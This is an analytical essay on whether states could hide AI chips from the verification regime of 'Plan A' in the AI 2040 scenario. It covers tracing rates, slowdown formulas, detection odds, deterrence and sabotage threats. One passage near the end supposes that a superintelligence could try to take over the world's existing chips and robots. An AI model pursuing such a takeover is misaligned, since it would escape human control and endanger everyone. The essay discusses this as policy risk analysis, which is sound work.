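If a treaty's initial register of chips is incomplete, a state may have hidden some. The danger depends on how many it hid and how long it would need to train a forbidden model on them. The fullest public attempt to estimate both accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is meant as advice, not a forecast. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task.

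Under the deal, the two countries trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Auditors at the fabs make sure new chips go there too. In one branch of the story, China holds some chips back for a secret project.

### What the percentages are shares of

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It assumes that China is competent at hiding them and the United States at carrying out the scenario's policies. The supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that the project is discovered later.

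The branch about China's secret project uses a smaller number, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives a different figure. It says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but a few paragraphs later it says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in inspected data centres. These claims differ greatly in how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that were still true in 2029, 1.5% of the world's stock would be about ten times as large as 1.5% of China's.

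| Figure | Share of what | H100-equivalents, if the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | World total that China could divert | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 0.75% (the median) | World total that China could divert | 1.5 million |
| 0.25% (the secret project in the story) | World total | 500,000 |
| 1.5% untraced | All existing chips | 3 million |
| 1.5% untraced | China's chips only | 300,000 |

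The supplement's interval fits the claim about the world much better than the claim about China. At its upper end, China would be hiding 2.8 million of its 20 million H100-equivalents, so the United States would have located only 86% of China's chips.

In *Plan A*, a post that appeared the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) calls the covert-project model a current best guess. He writes that many team members had different intuitions about it and that they still have substantial uncertainty. He also thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably.

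### Could investigators find 98.5% of the chips?

Nobody can account for AI chips today as well as Plan A's investigators are supposed to. Koopmanschap and Barten used a count in which researchers had traced only 78% of frontier chips to their owners. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled to China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The world had roughly 22 million at the end of 2025, so the uncertainty about smuggled chips in one country is about 6% of the total, four times the 1.5% that Plan A's investigators are supposed to miss.

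The comparison slightly understates what investigators in the scenario could find, because they would have sales records and the right to inspect. Growth in the total stock of chips would also help them, since even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.8% of a stock of 200 million. But smuggling may grow along with the market. If smuggled chips stayed at 3% of the world's total, there would be 6 million of them by 2029, and investigators would have to find half of those to locate 98.5% of all chips, even if they found every chip that wasn't smuggled.

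New chips may also be harder to control than Astral Codex Ten suggests. The post calls controlling them easy because so few companies design AI chips and so few factories make them. But TSMC, one of those factories, made dies that ended up in Huawei's processors.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owns, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. He adds that the project's own assessment of its verification plan lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The 98.5% is therefore best read as a target for governments that prepare well.

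A hidden project could not easily make up the difference with ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange in secret.

### How much slower a small project would be

AI researchers learn largely by running experiments. Suppose a large experiment uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months. The secret project in the scenario could run 20 of these a year, while the rest of the world, with 100 million H100-equivalents for research, could run 4,000.

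Research would not necessarily go 200 times slower, because a small team can choose its experiments carefully and learn from other people's results. A simple way to express this is

slowdown = (visible computing power / hidden computing power)^α

where α measures how strongly research speed depends on computing power. If α is 1, the secret project works 200 times more slowly than the visible industry. If α is 0.5, it works about 14 times more slowly, and if α is 0.3, about 5 times. Nobody has measured α well for frontier research.

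In the scenario, companies would have reached superintelligence in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. If superintelligence was about one year of full-speed work away, a project working 14 times more slowly would need 14 years. This calculation is an illustration, not the scenario's model, but it agrees with Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage.

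The wait depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock. With α at 0.5, a project at the bottom of the supplement's interval would need about 22 years, and one at the top would need 6.

The danger from hidden chips also depends on how advanced AI is when the deal starts. According to the paper, covert projects become much more worrying if governments wait until AI systems are already doing most AI research. A state could then copy a capable model before signing and use its hidden chips to run the model as a team of researchers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a small stock might support a very large number of artificial researchers.

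### How better algorithms shorten the wait

A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing power. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computing power as the hidden project can put into one training run. If that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the project has to wait

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

years. The estimates that Barnett cites put g between 3 and 60. The table adds lower values and shows how likely the project would be to stay hidden for the whole wait if outsiders had a 20% chance of finding it each year.

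| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait | Chance of staying hidden until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 8% |
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 23% |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 39% |
| 10 times | 2 years | 64% |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 78% |

A ten-year wait is possible only if g is at most about 1.6, roughly half the lowest estimate Barnett cites. Plan A therefore depends on governments slowing the discovery of better algorithms. In the scenario, they do this while letting the number of monitored chips grow quickly, because a new idea can reach a secret project much more easily than a shipment of chips can.

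But Plan A also makes AI research public, so a hidden project would learn of every published advance. Publication is meant to make companies invest less in discoveries they can't keep to themselves. Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, has accepted that regulation would have to do most of the slowing, according to a comment in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project. Another participant doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because officials would struggle to tell a dangerous advance from a harmless one. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, halving the pace would reduce the yearly gain to about 1.7 times and make the wait 8.4 years. If they would otherwise improve tenfold, the wait would be only four years even at half the pace.

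Published estimates of algorithmic progress may overstate the efficiency gains a small project can expect. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have far more computing power than their experiments used, so it would capture more of the gain, though perhaps not all of it.

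Governments could respond by keeping the research secret. One participant in the same discussion compared this to American secrecy about military radar and wanted both countries to post officials in each other's laboratories. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it secretly.

### The chance of staying hidden over time

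If outsiders have the same chance d of finding a project each year, the chance that it stays hidden for t years is (1 − d)^t. When d is 20%, that chance is 33% for five years and 11% for ten.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Hidden after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

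Nobody knows which row applies to a covert AI project. One way to estimate the risk is from the size of its staff, since people have often exposed secret programmes. If each member has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing the project in a given year, whether by defecting, talking or making a mistake, the yearly risk of exposure is about 5% for a staff of 100, 22% for 500 and 63% for 2,000. A government that used AI systems in place of most of its researchers would have far fewer people who could reveal the project.

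Assuming a constant 20% yearly chance of discovery may also understate the chance of long concealment. Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless, with a 35% yearly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 20%. After ten years, outsiders would have found nearly all the careless projects but only 40% of the careful ones. Overall, 31% would still be hidden, almost three times the 11% in the table. A government that trusts its own secrecy will assume that its project is a careful one, with a 60% chance of staying hidden that long.

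The risk probably also changes over a project's life. Diverting the chips involves suppliers, transport and false records, while running them afterwards may involve only one guarded building. The paper predicts that detection will improve in the 2030s through inventions such as reliable lie detectors. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but that confidence depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to work.

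The hidden chips would also wear out. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion guessed that most AI chips break after about five years. Even if only a tenth failed each year, only about 174,000 of 500,000 would still work after a decade. The secret programme could replace the first year's losses with processors from about 1,600 wafers, assuming 63 dies per wafer and a 50% yield. That is less than 0.5% of a large fab's yearly output, so wear would limit the programme only if inspectors noticed diversions that small.

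### When the risk of discovery deters

A government that weighs the expected results will avoid a covert project if

p × G < q × r × C

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, G is the gain if it does, q is the chance that others discover it first, r is the chance that they then respond, and C is the loss their response would cause.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting. But a low chance of success is not enough to support that conclusion. If p is 10%, q is 90% and others always respond, the project is worth attempting when the gain is more than nine times the loss. A leader may think the gain is far larger than that if they believe the first superintelligence will settle who dominates the world, or may think the loss is small if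 they expect only a few years of sanctions.

Faster algorithms considerably lower the benefit needed to justify a secret project. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the project has a 39% chance of staying hidden. Assuming it succeeds if nobody finds it, the benefit of success only has to be 1.6 times the loss from being caught for the project to be worthwhile. If others respond to only half of the violations they discover, 0.8 times that loss is enough.

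There are good reasons to expect r to be well below 1. The supplement's estimate concerns chips that China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, so American agencies might have strong suspicions and still be unable to convince their allies. The mistaken American claim about aluminium tubes in Iraq would make other governments more cautious about such accusations. Accusing China would also risk the whole deal, so an American president might prefer to ignore a small violation.

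Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that if the deal slows American companies, China benefits even if its secret project fails. This is a good reason for China to sign, but it would get that benefit without cheating. The argument for cheating is stronger if Chinese leaders expect the deal to collapse anyway, because hidden chips would then serve as insurance. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026. A state that expects this deal to end the same way has little to lose by being caught.

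Fear of AI could deter governments from cheating. Some participants in the project's discussion thought governments alarmed enough to sign such a deal would not want to build the forbidden system in secret. Others answered that each government would still gain power by going somewhat beyond the agreed limit, wherever it was set. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger would depend on how dangerous leaders believed AI beyond that limit to be.

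### If all the other chips are gone

Some people want governments to destroy most AI chips, along with the fabs and EUV machines that make them. This would make a hidden stock much more valuable. In Plan A, 500,000 H100-equivalents are 0.25% of the world's total. If governments left only a million in use elsewhere, the same stock would be a third of the total.

The AI Futures Project describes a possible scenario in which talks about restarting AI development have dragged on until 2040 without a result. In that scenario, a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. The same 100,000 chips would give little advantage in Plan A, because inspected data centres would be running much stronger AI by then.

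The critic who proposed dismantling the industry replied that espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, and that governments serious enough to blow up their own EUV machines would then bomb it. He added that a superintelligence without factories or robots would need to build them, which others would notice. In Plan A, by contrast, it could try to take over the enormous number of chips and robots that already exist. Destroying chips therefore gives a hidden project a larger lead but leaves fewer chips and robots for it to exploit. The AI Futures Project has modelled both situations and says it isn't obvious which is safer.

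New ways of making computers could weaken either plan. Another reader of the project's blog predicts that analogue machines, which calculate directly with physical processes, will be at least a million times more efficient than today's chips and will start to spread between 2030 and 2035. The comment offers no evidence for those dates, and promising laboratory devices often take decades to become products. Still, a state with advanced AI engineers might find a method that needs no EUV machine or pure photoresist, and inspectors would not know which purchases to look for. Plan A makes this more likely in one respect, because it gives everyone access to AI as capable as the best human scientists. But the data centres running those systems would be inspected, so auditors might notice someone asking for help with an unusual chip factory.

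### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Deterrence could also work without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such sabotage is easy enough that this stand-off already exists.

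Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied that their proposal has an observability problem, because rivals have to know how close a project is to superintelligence to sabotage it in time. They can watch chips, buildings and electricity use, but an advance in algorithms might bring a project much closer to its goal without changing any of these. Rivals could also attack a harmless project by mistake.

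The chance of a false alarm accumulates over time, just as the chance of discovery does. If intelligence agencies have a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that an honest state is cheating, that state has a 40% chance of facing at least one false accusation over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If accusations lead to air strikes, honesty gives the state limited protection, so it has more reason to keep some hidden chips in reserve.

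Arnold's objection is especially strong for small hidden projects. A data centre with a million chips is easy to find and hard to defend, so the threat of sabotage is credible. A project spread over several modest sites may survive because nobody knows where they are. Plan A partly avoids this difficulty by making declared data centres the targets, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that had proof of a violation but could not find the hidden chips could still threaten the much larger number of chips whose location it knew. It would need very good evidence before carrying out the threat, because the other side could destroy its data centres in return.
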